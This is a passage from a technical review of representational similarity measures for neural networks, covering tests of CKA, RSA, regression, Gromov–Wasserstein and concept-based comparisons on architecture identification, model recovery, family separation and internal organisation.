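$$P = J + \alpha C, \qquad P^t = J + \alpha^t C^t,$$

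because $J$ and $C$ multiply to zero. Centring removes $J$ again, so the new CKA is ordinary CKA applied to $C^t$. With a linear kernel and $t = 2$, the strengths of the principal components enter as eighth powers instead of fourth powers. This version would therefore be even less sensitive than linear CKA to the loss of a weak component.

Another version multiplies the matrices of several layers to compare whole networks instead of single layers. The paper reports the best results so far for correlation with accuracy and output differences in both language and vision. These are the two ReSi tests with only 45 overlapping pairs per setting, and their results vary most between architectures.

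In both cases, the researchers who proposed the measure also evaluated it. They can choose the number of neighbours, the number of steps or the layers to combine, which makes such a measure easier to fit to a public benchmark than one without these settings. Klabunde and colleagues had less at stake in their comparison, because they had proposed none of the 24 measures and used recommended settings for most.

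## Recognising which architecture produced a representation

ReSi compares only networks that share an architecture. Neuroscientists usually compare one brain with several models of different architectures to find out which model works most like the brain, and they don't know the correct answer in advance. Researchers can test a similarity measure for this task by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they know. They record the network's activations and compare them with those of several candidates, including a second network of the same architecture. The measure passes if it gives that second network the highest score.

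Rehearsals are needed because very different models get nearly the same scores against real brains. In *System identification of neural systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung used linear regression on the activations of convolutional networks and transformers to predict recordings from macaque visual cortex. In three of the four brain regions, the standard deviation of the scores across models was only 0.016 to 0.023. Here too, the measure may be too insensitive.

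Researchers still draw conclusions about architecture from such scores. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) compares six convolutional networks and two vision transformers with EEG recordings. It reports that the deeper layers of the transformers match the brain better, and attributes this partly to their attention mechanism.

### Six networks with a known answer

Han and colleagues used six image classifiers. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional. CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning it passes activity through some layers repeatedly. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternately combines information across image patches and within each patch. Each network was the hidden target in turn. The correct candidate had the same design and training data as the target but a different seed, except for the Mixer, where it had identical weights.

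Han and colleagues made the test easy on purpose, to find an upper limit on what the measures could achieve with a brain. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, whereas electrode recordings typically cover a few hundred neurons, and the activations contained no noise.

The linear regression test fitted each layer of a candidate network to each target unit, with a penalty on large weights, and tested the predictions on held-out images. A layer's score was the median correlation across units, and a candidate's score was that of its best layer. The correct network scored highest for most target layers, but a different architecture scored higher at several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S predicted some layers of ResNet18 better than a second ResNet18 did. Someone who took those ResNet18 layers for brain recordings would conclude that the brain region has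 recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. A recurrent network resembles a ResNet with the same weights in every layer, but ResNet18's weights differ between layers.

Linear CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target. However, some other candidates scored almost as high, even when the correct candidate was an exact copy of the target. When Han and colleagues used all the units of the target layers instead of 3,000, the correct networks scored clearly higher than the others.

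### How far ahead the right network is

To measure the size of the lead, Han and colleagues define an *identifiability index*. If $s_{\text{same}}$ is the score of the candidate with the target's architecture and $\bar s_{\text{other}}$ is the average score of the others, then

$$\text{identifiability index} = \frac{s_{\text{same}} - \bar s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{same}} + \bar s_{\text{other}}}.$$

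An index of 0 means that the correct network scores the same as the average rival. A positive index doesn't guarantee a correct identification, because the formula uses the average rival's score and not the best one's. Suppose the correct network scores 0.80, one rival scores 0.82 and the other four score 0.60. The index is 0.11, although a wrong network scores highest. If all five rivals score 0.75 instead, the index is only 0.03, even though the correct network scores highest.

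The index was higher in deeper layers and depended strongly on the images. Photographs and pictures of synthetic objects gave higher values than texture and noise images, even in early layers. This matters because neuroscientists often use texture and noise to study early visual regions. Photographs from the web worked as well as or better than images from ImageNet, which all the networks were trained on, so the test images don't have to come from the training distribution.

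The number of images may explain part of the difference. The texture and noise set had 135, while each of the others had at least 3,000. If both layers have an effective dimension of 16, the null baseline of CKA is 0.12 with 135 images and 0.005 with 3,000. A higher baseline raises the scores of both right and wrong candidates, which lowers the index. With fewer images, regression also has less data for learning its weights.

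### Recognising a class of architecture

No candidate model will match a brain in every detail, so a neuroscientist may only want to know whether a region works more like a convolutional network or a transformer, regardless of the number of layers. Han and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can make this distinction. Their candidates were 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers, excluding the target's exact architecture. For each target layer, they checked whether the average scores of the two classes differed significantly.

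| Target | Class | Layers included in the study | Layers without a significant difference, CKA | Layers without a significant difference, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | convolutional | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | convolutional | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 24 | 7 | 1 |

CKA had ranked the exact architecture first every time, but it recognised the class no better than regression did. The scores of the two classes overlapped at almost every layer, even where their averages differed, so the outcome can depend on which members of each class a researcher includes. This is a problem for a study with only two transformers. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* partly addresses it by comparing a convolutional network and a transformer trained with the same objective, but it includes only one such pair.

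*Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity* (2024) used regression in a similar test to tell whether a hidden network was an image model or a video model. For two transformer targets, candidates of the correct kind made better predictions. For ResNet-50, an image model, the image models scored higher on average, but the difference was significant in only three layers. For a convolutional video model, the difference was significant in all but the early layers.

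Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicts the macaque recordings about as well as it predicts a second AlexNet, or slightly better. The two scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different data, but they suggest that even a model with exactly the right architecture might not score much higher against the brain than current models do.

### Recovering a model from simulated human choices

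The tests by Han and colleagues left out the noise found in real data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) added a realistic amount of noise, using human judgments instead of brain recordings. In the THINGS odd-one-out task, people see three photographs of objects and choose the one that fits least well with the other two. The dataset contains 4.7 million choices about 1,854 images.

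To predict these choices from a network, Avitan and Golan multiply its last representation $X$ by a matrix $W$ and compute the inner products $S = XW(XW)^\top$ between images. The predicted odd one out is the image that doesn't belong to the most similar pair. To allow for variation between people, they give each choice a probability. For the images $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$p(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T)+\exp(S_{ac}/T)+\exp(S_{bc}/T)} .$$

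A higher temperature $T$ makes the choices more random. The simulation then has four steps:

1. Fit $W$ to the human choices for each of 20 vision models, and set $T$ so that the simulated choices are as variable as human ones. A person agrees with the majority of other people in 67.8 percent of cases.
2. Choose one fitted model and draw artificial choices from its probabilities.
3. Fit all 20 models to the artificial choices from scratch, including the one that generated them.
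4. Test every model on choices about new images, and check whether the generating model predicts them best.

Avitan and Golan ran this procedure 600 times for each dataset size, 30 times per model. Guessing would identify the right model 5 percent of the time. The procedure did so less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand training choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80 percent of the time with 4.2 million.

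Adding ten more models, for a total of 30, lowered the success rate to about 70 percent. The best-predicting model shared the generating model's type of training objective in 73.7 percent of cases and its architectural type (convolutional network or vision transformer) in 70.3 percent. These rates are low for questions with only two or three possible answers.

### Why the generating model can lose

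A model can predict the data it generated less accurately than another model does, because its $W$ has to be learned again from noisy choices. With its original $W$, it would predict the choices as well as the noise allows. The fitting procedure also penalises $W$ for departing from a plain rescaling of the representation. A network whose distances between images were originally far from human judgments needs a large change, which the penalty discourages, while another network may need a much smaller one.

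The errors fit this explanation. Models whose distances had changed most during the fit to human choices were the hardest to recover. The procedure was also systematically biased towards certain models. It often picked a ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained on images and captions, even when another model had generated the data. This network was already relatively close to human judgments before any fitting. A high effective dimension after fitting also made the generating model harder to recover.

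The number of adjustable weights doesn't seem to be the main cause of the poor recovery. A layer with 2,048 units gives $W$ about 4.2 million entries, too many for the choices to determine with only about 1,000 training images in each simulation. But recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 principal components.

### The trade between fit and identification

Restricting $W$ makes the right model easier to find, but it also makes every model less accurate at predicting human choices. The table gives the results for the 20 models on the real human data, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33.

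| What the fit may change | Average accuracy | Worst and best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.37 and 0.54 |
| The weight of each unit | 0.49 | 0.40 and 0.56 |
| Any linear map to 30 dimensions | 0.56 | 0.51 and 0.59 |
| Any linear map | 0.55 | 0.51 and 0.60 |

Fitting a full linear map raises the average by 12 percentage points and roughly halves the gap between the best and worst models. The models improve partly by becoming more alike. Their tables of distances between images differed widely before the fit and were much more similar afterwards.

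A rigid comparison isn't always safer, however. Avitan and Golan used the same restriction to generate the data and to fit the models, so the better recovery without fitting applies when people's judgments follow some network's unmodified distances. If people use the same features with different weights, a rigid comparison could reject the right network.

*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compared regression with RSA in simulations. Regression was better at choosing the right model when the simulated responses were direct weighted sums of the model's features. RSA, with correlation distance, was better when the responses came from the model's geometry and passed through an S-shaped function. A measure's success in a recovery test therefore depends partly on how the researchers generate the data.

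Another way to separate the models is to choose better inputs. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks that share one architecture but learned different tasks, such as recognising faces or reconstructing them. For random pictures of artificial faces seen from the front, the networks predicted human similarity judgments about equally well. Guo and colleagues then optimised pairs of faces so that the networks disagreed about them. With these pairs, the networks differed significantly in how well they predicted human judgments, and in simulations it was easier to identify which network had generated the data. The comparison fitted no weights and only selected a layer, so it doesn't show how much such inputs would help with a flexible fit.

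### Separating families of models

A less direct test is whether networks of the same kind get higher similarity scores with one another than with other networks. Wu and colleagues compared representations from the layer before the output in 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. The models came from six families: 14 ordinary convolutional networks and four vision transformers trained with labels, four convolutional networks and five transformers trained without labels, four Swin transformers, and four ConvNeXts. The last two families are hybrids, since Swin transformers restrict attention to local windows and ConvNeXts are convolutional networks that borrow design features from transformers.

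For every two families, they calculated $d'$ (d-prime), which Bo and colleagues had used for trained and untrained networks:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\text{within}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores for pairs of models from the same family, and the other two symbols are the same quantities for pairs from different families. If the means are 0.80 and 0.65 and both standard deviations are 0.05, $d'$ is 3. Dividing by the spread lets us compare measures with different scales. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a $d'$ of 2 means that a within-family pair has a higher score than a between-family pair 92 percent of the time.

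Wu and colleagues also calculated the silhouette score and the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random within-family pair scores higher than a random between-family pair. The silhouette score compares each model's average distance $a$ from its own family with its average distance $b$ from another family, as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The table also includes results from *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, a follow-up in which the same group tested more measures on the same 35 models.

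| Measure | $d'$, first study | $d'$, follow-up | Silhouette, first study | Area under ROC curve, first study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
| Linear CKA | – | 3.91 | – | – |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 2.96 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 2.09 | 0.13 | 0.814 |
| PWCCA | – | 1.55 | – | – |
| SVCCA | – | 1.02 | – | – |

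The values of $d'$ make the separation look cleaner than it is. If the scores were normally distributed, RSA's $d'$ of 3.95 would correspond to an area of 0.997, but its area is 0.926. This is probably because $d'$ is averaged over pairs of families, while the area pools all the scores. Four ConvNeXts give only six within-family pairs, and if those six scores happen to be nearly equal, the family's $d'$ is very high. By area, soft matching and Procrustes are practically tied.

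Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter measures separate families better. Among the measures that map one network onto another, $d'$ falls as the mapping becomes more flexible, from soft matching to Procrustes to linear predictivity. But strictness can't explain the whole ranking. Linear CKA is invariant to all rotations and soft matching isn't, yet linear CKA has a higher $d'$. Linear CKA also separates the families better than normalised Procrustes, although both are invariant to the same transformations. CKA gives more weight to the strongest principal components, so the families may differ mainly in those components. That would also explain the low $d'$ values for PWCCA and SVCCA, which give more weight to weak components.

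### Combining several measures

The follow-up also combines all seven measures using *similarity network fusion*, a method from genetics. Each measure gives a graph of the models, with stronger links between more similar ones. The method repeatedly updates each graph with the average of the others, passing similarity along the links between each model and its five nearest neighbours. It then averages the graphs. This strengthens links that several measures support and tends to weaken those that appear under only one.

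The fused scores reach a $d'$ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. Part of this gain probably comes from the smoothing, because passing similarity between neighbours makes the scores inside a cluster more uniform. Halving the spread of the scores doubles $d'$ even if the gap between the means stays the same. The fused score of two networks also depends on which other networks are in the collection, so fusion can help to sort a large set of models but can't replace a measure that needs only the two representations being compared.

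The same study applied the measures to brain scans of four people who looked at the same 1,000 photographs. A good measure should rate the same brain region in two people as more alike than two different regions. Measures based on distances between inputs or on the responses of single units again separated the regions better than linear predictivity did, and the fused version had a $d'$ of 21.45. The regions are defined by anatomy and known function, so the result doesn't depend on how someone sorted artificial networks into families.

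### Whether families ought to separate

The family test counts a high similarity score between two different architectures as an error. But training on the same images may lead different architectures to similar representations, as hypotheses about the convergence of large models suggest. If so, a measure that finds little difference between them is right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the expectation of separate families rests on human intuition. Linear predictivity's low $d'$ may mean that the measure misses differences, or that the families share much of their linearly readable information.

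The fused scores in the follow-up don't fully support the chosen families either. When an algorithm grouped the models, networks trained without labels tended to cluster together across architectures. ResNets trained without labels were closer to transformers trained without labels than to ResNets trained with labels. The Swin transformers and ConvNeXts clustered with networks trained to fill in missing parts of images. How a network is trained can therefore matter more than its architecture, though some of these clusters changed with another set of images.

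A measure could also separate families by features that have little to do with what the networks learned. The best evidence comes from an earlier family test. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, proposed a distance between the predictions that penalised linear regression makes from two representations. It uses the matrix $M_X$ from the calculation with random targets, which turns target values into predictions, with the penalty set to $n\lambda$ and both representations scaled to the same total variance:

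$$d_\lambda^2 = \|M_X - M_Y\|_F^2 .$$

They describe this as the largest difference in predictions over all tasks of a fixed size. Strictly, the formula adds up the differences over a complete set of unrelated tasks, so it is an upper limit on the largest difference. As in the earlier calculation, the size of the penalty determines whether the distance behaves more like CCA or CKA.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues used GULP and older measures to compare the last hidden layers of 37 networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 images. All the measures separated the ResNets from the EfficientNets and ConvNeXts, two other convolutional families, and GULP with $\lambda = 1$ did so most clearly. To measure how compact each family was, they divided the root-mean-square distance between all pairs of networks by the root-mean-square distance between pairs within the family. By this ratio, CKA and Procrustes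 were often competitive with GULP.

Then they repeated the analysis with untrained versions of the networks. Under CKA, Procrustes and GULP, the ResNets, EfficientNets and ConvNeXts again formed separate clusters. Untrained networks haven't learned anything, so these clusters must come from the designs themselves, for example from how the layers filter, rescale and average an image. Boix-Adserà and colleagues present clustering by architecture as a strength of their distance, but a measure can pass a family test without detecting anything the networks learned.

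Training also adds differences. Networks trained without labels form clusters that cut across architectures, which design alone can't explain. RSA and soft matching also reliably separate ordinary convolutional networks trained with labels from those trained without, but this is weaker evidence. The four trained without labels are all ResNet-50s, while the 14 trained with labels include AlexNet, VGGs and ResNets of several depths, so some of the similarity among the four may come from their shared design. Running the family test on untrained copies of the same 35 models would show how much separation each measure finds before training.

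Whether such features count as incidental depends on the purpose. Any trace that a design leaves can help identify an artificial network's architecture, but a neuroscientist can't rely on the same traces, because a brain doesn't share the technical details of either a ConvNeXt or a ResNet. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) proposes a comparison that uses other brains as the reference instead of a list of architectures. It checks whether the dimensions of one person's brain responses that a model can predict are the same ones that other people's brain responses predict. Two models with equal overall accuracy can differ in this respect.

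## Networks with equal performance and different internal organisation

The hardest test for a similarity measure is to distinguish two networks that have the same architecture and perform equally well, but differ in how the computation is divided among their units. In easier tests, a measure can tell networks apart by technical traces of their architectures, or by the loss of accuracy that many training conditions cause. Pairs without these differences are also hard to construct. Their behaviour can't prove that the networks differ, so researchers have to create the difference during training and then confirm it with a method other than the measure being tested.

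We can infer little about what a similarity score should be from equal performance alone. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, found that representations with a similarity close to 1 almost always supported similar accuracy, but that similar accuracy often occurred with low similarity. A high score is therefore good evidence that two representations serve a task equally well, but this finding doesn't establish whether it is also evidence that the networks are organised alike.

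### Turning units into specialists

Bertram and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The network's second convolutional layer ends in 800 units, which feed directly into the ten class scores. In an ordinary network of this kind, many units respond to several digits. They added a term to the training loss to make the units specialise in single digits.

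They took each unit's activations over a batch of 256 images, scaled this list to length 1 and called it $z_i$. They also noted which digit the unit preferred, meaning the one with the highest average activation. If $P(i)$ is the set of other units with the same preference as unit $i$, and $A$ is the set of units that have at least one such partner, the added term is

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} -\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.07 .$$

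The term is small when units that prefer the same digit respond alike and units that prefer different digits don't. The full loss is the usual classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this term, so $\lambda$ controls how strongly the units cluster. The table compares the ordinary network with networks trained using different values of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | RSA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
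|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.706 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.466 | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| 50 | 0.983 | 0.284 | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.925 |

### Comparing the arrangement of units

RSA and CKA treat each input as a point and compare how the points are arranged. Bertram and colleagues instead treat each unit as a point, placed according to which inputs it responds to. They compress each unit's responses into ten components, build a graph linking units with similar responses, and derive each unit's coordinates from the graph. Specialised units form separate clusters, while units with mixed responses form a continuous cloud.

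The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* compares the shapes of two such clouds. It looks for a pairing under which units that are close together in one network have partners that are close together in the other. If $C_{ii'}$ is the distance between units $i$ and $i'$ in the first network and $D_{jj'}$ the distance between units $j$ and $j'$ in the second, then

$$\text{GW} = \sqrt{\min_P \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left(C_{ii'} - D_{jj'}\right)^2 P_{ij}P_{i'j'}},$$

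where $P$ is a soft pairing of the kind used in soft matching. To get a similarity, Bertram and colleagues divide this distance by the distance between the reference cloud and a cloud shrunk to a single point, and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose one network has four units at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another has two units at 0 and two at 3. The best pairing keeps the units in order and gives a distance of 1. Shrinking the first network's units to a single point gives a distance of 1.58, so the similarity is $1 - 1/1.58 = 0.37$.

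### The main comparison

For the main comparison, Bertram and colleagues trained networks from 20 seeds with $\lambda = 0$ and from 20 seeds with $\lambda = 10$. The similarity scores for the ordinary networks are below 1, so they presumably come from comparing networks with different seeds.

| Quantity | Ordinary | Clustered | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 | no |
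| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 | no |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 | no |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 | yes |
| Attribution entropy, 800 units | 5.919 | 5.756 | yes |
| Attribution overlap, 800 units | 0.463 | 0.407 | yes |
| Assortativity, 800 units | 0.077 | 0.086 | yes |
| Attribution entropy, 32 channels | 3.232 | 3.097 | yes |
| Attribution overlap, 32 channels | 0.902 | 0.889 | no |
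| Assortativity, 32 channels | 0.277 | 0.501 | yes |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 | yes |

The rows on attribution and assortativity test whether the networks are organised differently. Attribution measures how much each unit contributes to a digit's score, by multiplying the unit's activation by the size of the score's gradient with respect to it. Because the 800 units feed directly into the class scores, this product is exactly how much the score would change if the unit were set to zero. Low entropy means that a few units make most of the contribution, and low overlap means that different digits depend on different units. To measure assortativity, Bertram and colleagues link units that have similar weights and calculate how consistently linked units prefer the same digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always.

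These differences vary in size. An entropy of 5.919 corresponds to an even spread over about 372 units, and 5.756 to an even spread over about 316, so the score for a digit still depends on hundreds of units in the clustered networks. The clearest change is in the second convolutional layer, where assortativity among the 32 channels nearly doubles. Bertram and colleagues call the internal architectures fundamentally different, which is a strong description of the changes in attribution.

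The evidence on blur is weaker. Accuracy differs significantly when averaged over the three strongest levels of blur, but not at any single level, and the clustered networks do slightly better at the mildest level. Accuracy on clean images also differs significantly, at 98.6 percent for the ordinary networks and 98.3 percent for the clustered ones. Performance is therefore only approximately equal, but a gap of 30 images in 10,000 could hardly explain the fall in Gromov–Wasserstein similarity.

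### Whether the measures should have noticed

The older measures are more sensitive to clustering than the comparison at $\lambda = 10$ suggests. Ding and colleagues used the average distance between seeds as the threshold for detecting a change. By that threshold, RSA, CKA and Procrustes all miss the change at $\lambda = 10$ but detect it at $\lambda = 50$, where RSA falls to 0.897, compared with 0.958 between ordinary networks. Their scores rank the networks correctly by amount of clustering, but a moderate amount changes the scores no more than a new seed does. Bertram and colleagues also computed Procrustes on only the 15 strongest principal components, so it could not detect changes confined to weaker ones.

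One could reply that these measures ignore rotation on purpose, and that a rotation can turn units that each respond to one pattern into units that respond to several. Suppose one unit responds to pattern $p$ and another to pattern $q$, where the patterns are uncorrelated and equally strong. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the units $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$. Both now respond to both patterns, but the distances between inputs are unchanged and the next layer can undo the rotation. Bertram and colleagues partly grant this. They write that others had already established how closely these measures are tied to linear readouts, and that the measures were not designed to show that two networks share a circuit. They present the controlled manipulation and the new measure as their own contribution.

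The reply supports the measures but not everything people infer from them. Someone who wants to know whether a linear classifier could use two representations equally well can ignore how the units are organised. But anyone who wants to remove the units responsible for a behaviour, or apply an explanation of one network's circuits to another, needs to know whether the two networks are organised in the same way, which a CKA of 0.976 doesn't establish.

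The added loss clusters the units and Gromov–Wasserstein similarity detects clustering, so a large response is unsurprising. The high similarity between ordinary networks is more informative, because it shows that changing the seed doesn't cause the same response. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that their loss changes both the sharpness of the units' responses and the connections between them at once, that their network is shallow, and that nobody has yet validated the measure against known circuit differences between separate systems.

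They also applied it to recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex and to several trained models, 17 datasets in all. From each they drew about 100 neurons or units, either spread widely over the cloud or taken from ten tight groups, and compared the sample with the full population. For the retina, RSA was higher for the grouped sample (0.95) than for the spread-out one (0.89), even though the grouped sample covered the cloud less well. There were exceptions, such as an artificial network that predicts activity in mouse visual cortex, where RSA was 0.75 for the grouped sample and 0.88 for the spread-out one. Gromov–Wasserstein similarity separated the two kinds of sample, but this is weak evidence for the measure because Bertram and colleagues had used the same cloud to choose the samples.

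### Would soft matching detect the difference?

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced soft matching, which pairs single units without rotating the space. Its value should therefore change when specialised units replace mixed ones, which makes it an obvious candidate for this test. Bertram and colleagues did not include it among the eight measures they studied.

To pass, however, soft matching must give a larger distance between an ordinary and a clustered network than between two ordinary networks from different seeds, whose units also differ. It might, because a specialist unit has no close counterpart among mixed units, but the result depends on how much single units vary between seeds.

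Even if soft matching passed, it would not replace the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) describes soft matching as a Wasserstein distance, which compares the responses of units in one network directly with those in the other. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares only the distances between units within each network. In the example with $p$ and $q$, the two units are equally far apart before and after the rotation, so a Gromov–Wasserstein distance computed directly from the responses would be zero, while soft matching would give an average correlation of only 0.71 between paired units. Gromov–Wasserstein similarity would also be perfect for two networks with the same arrangement of clusters, even if the clusters in one responded to shapes and those in the other to colours.

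### Different features with the same distances

Networks can also perform equally well using different features if those features are correlated in the data. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built such cases for RSA. Their simplest example uses two formulas in place of networks. One compares points by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. For two clusters centred at $(1,8)$ and $(8,1)$, both formulas separate the clusters, and their tables of similarities correlate strongly. With the same formulas but clusters centred at $(1,1)$ and $(8,8)$, the correlation is low, because both centres lie in the same direction from the origin and only the distance formula separates the clusters.

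They then trained VGG-16 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. One network learned from the ordinary images, and the others from images with a single added pixel whose position revealed the class. Like the shortcut models in ReSi, these networks learned to rely on the added feature. They classified images perfectly with the pixel, but did little better than chance without it. The ordinary network did equally well with and without the pixel.

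Dujmović and colleagues computed the distances between the ten classes in the ordinary network, then searched for ten pixel positions whose distances from one another had a rank correlation of over 0.9 with those class distances. If cats and dogs were close together in the ordinary network, their pixels were close together in the image. In a second condition, the distances between pixels were uncorrelated with the class distances, and in a third they were negatively correlated.

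On images with the pixel, RSA scores between networks trained with matching positions were about as high as those between two ordinary networks. The scores were much lower in the other two conditions. On images without the pixel, the scores were low in all three conditions. The low scores for the other positions also counter the objection that all the networks might represent the images in the same way and differ only in their final classifiers. If they did, the positions of the pixels should not have affected the scores.

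The same method worked with brain data. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from macaques that had looked at 3,200 images in eight categories. They added a patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each image and chose its position by category, so that the distances between positions matched the distances between categories in the monkeys' visual cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the brain as well as one trained on photographs. The main score used averages for the eight categories, which give only 28 distances, but the full set of images gave similar results.

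Fitting the positions to the brain makes these cases artificial. A further experiment, with human brain data for 92 images, instead placed the pixels according to the ordinary hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near one another and faces near other faces, for example. These networks again matched the brain as well as a network trained on photographs, and networks with randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well. Many features could follow such a hierarchy, since dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as shape.

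These networks do arrange the categories in a similar way, so in one sense RSA is right about them. Dujmović and colleagues accept that someone who defines a representation by the distances within it can call the representations similar. They object to the further conclusion that the systems extract the same features. They also concede that their experiments don't show that such correlated features caused any published result. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, give a more realistic example. Using the same macaque recordings, they found that a good part of the networks' success in predicting brain activity came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects.

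Differences in how strongly networks represent features can also mislead RSA. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares small networks that each learned to report two features of varying difficulty. RSA scores should be highest for pairs of networks that learned the same two features, but the scores did not consistently reflect which features the networks shared.

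As a safeguard, Dujmović and colleagues (2022) recommend testing on more varied images and running controlled experiments that change one feature at a time. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) argues more firmly that researchers must manipulate the images to remove correlated features. The 2022 paper also suggests adding other measures, such as CKA, but this is unlikely to help much here, because CKA compares tables of inner products and the problem arises when different features produce similar tables.

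### Editing a concept and observing the effect

Researchers can also change the representation itself. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark called InterVenchA. It tests claims more specific than a CKA score, such as the claim that concept 17 in one model corresponds to concept 17 in another. The concepts come from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list.

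A match between concepts can mean two things, and the benchmark scores them separately. *Translation* means that one can encode an input with the first model's concepts and reconstruct the second model's activations from them. *Concept consistency* means that the same numbered concept carries the same information in both models. Dhimoila and colleagues test consistency in three ways:

- They train a probe that uses only a few of the first model's concepts, then apply it unchanged to the second model's concepts.
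- They find the concepts that the first model uses for attributes of faces, set the matching concepts in the second model to zero, and check whether probes lose the face attributes but can still classify ordinary images.
- They do the same for ten randomly chosen classes of image, which should become unrecognisable while the other classes stay intact.

In the last two tests, the score is the share of target information removed multiplied by the share of other information kept. Removing 90 percent and keeping 90 percent gives 0.81, while 50 percent for each gives 0.25. The table shows average scores for three vision models under each method Dhimoila and colleagues used to train the autoencoders.

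| Training of the autoencoders | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each model | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| With a penalty for poor translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| With a penalty for inconsistent concepts | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| With both penalties | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Crosscoder, codes of both models added together | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each model's code alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |

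The first row is a null control, since separately trained autoencoders number their concepts arbitrarily. The second row shows that good translation doesn't guarantee matching concepts. The last two rows concern the *crosscoder*, an existing method that adds the codes computed from both models. Its concepts seem to match well when the combined code is used, but that code contains information from both models. When each model's code is used alone, consistency drops to zero.

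Dhimoila and colleagues had no list of true concepts to check against, so they asked eight people to judge matches in 2,063 trials. Participants saw images that strongly activated a concept in one model and chose which of two sets of images from the other model matched. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants picked the supposed match in 66.5 percent of trials when the benchmark's probe transferred well, 58.6 percent when it transferred badly, and 51.7 percent for unaligned concepts. The order of these results supports the benchmark, but the differences are modest and the participants were colleagues and relatives.

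Setting a concept to zero provides evidence that correlation can't. Two concepts may be active for the same images even though one carries little of the information in question. Zeroing each one shows whether any information is lost, and whether the loss is limited to what the concept is supposed to represent. However, the benchmark mostly measures this loss with probes, so it shows what information an edit removes, but not whether the model relied on it.

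Editing concepts alone also doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. Suppose one network recognises dogs by their shape and another by an added pixel, and someone claims the two concepts match. If every dog in the test images has the pixel, removing either concept stops its network from recognising dogs, so the false match passes the test. Researchers would need images of dogs without the pixel, or of other things with it, to expose the false match.

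## How the choice of test inputs changes the result

Every similarity measure compares two matrices whose rows correspond to inputs the researcher has chosen. A measure's invariances concern changes to the columns, so they don't help decide which inputs to use. The result of testing a measure therefore depends on the inputs too. For instance, architectures were easier to tell apart with photographs than with textures, and networks trained on images with an added pixel could resemble ordinary networks only on images with that pixel.

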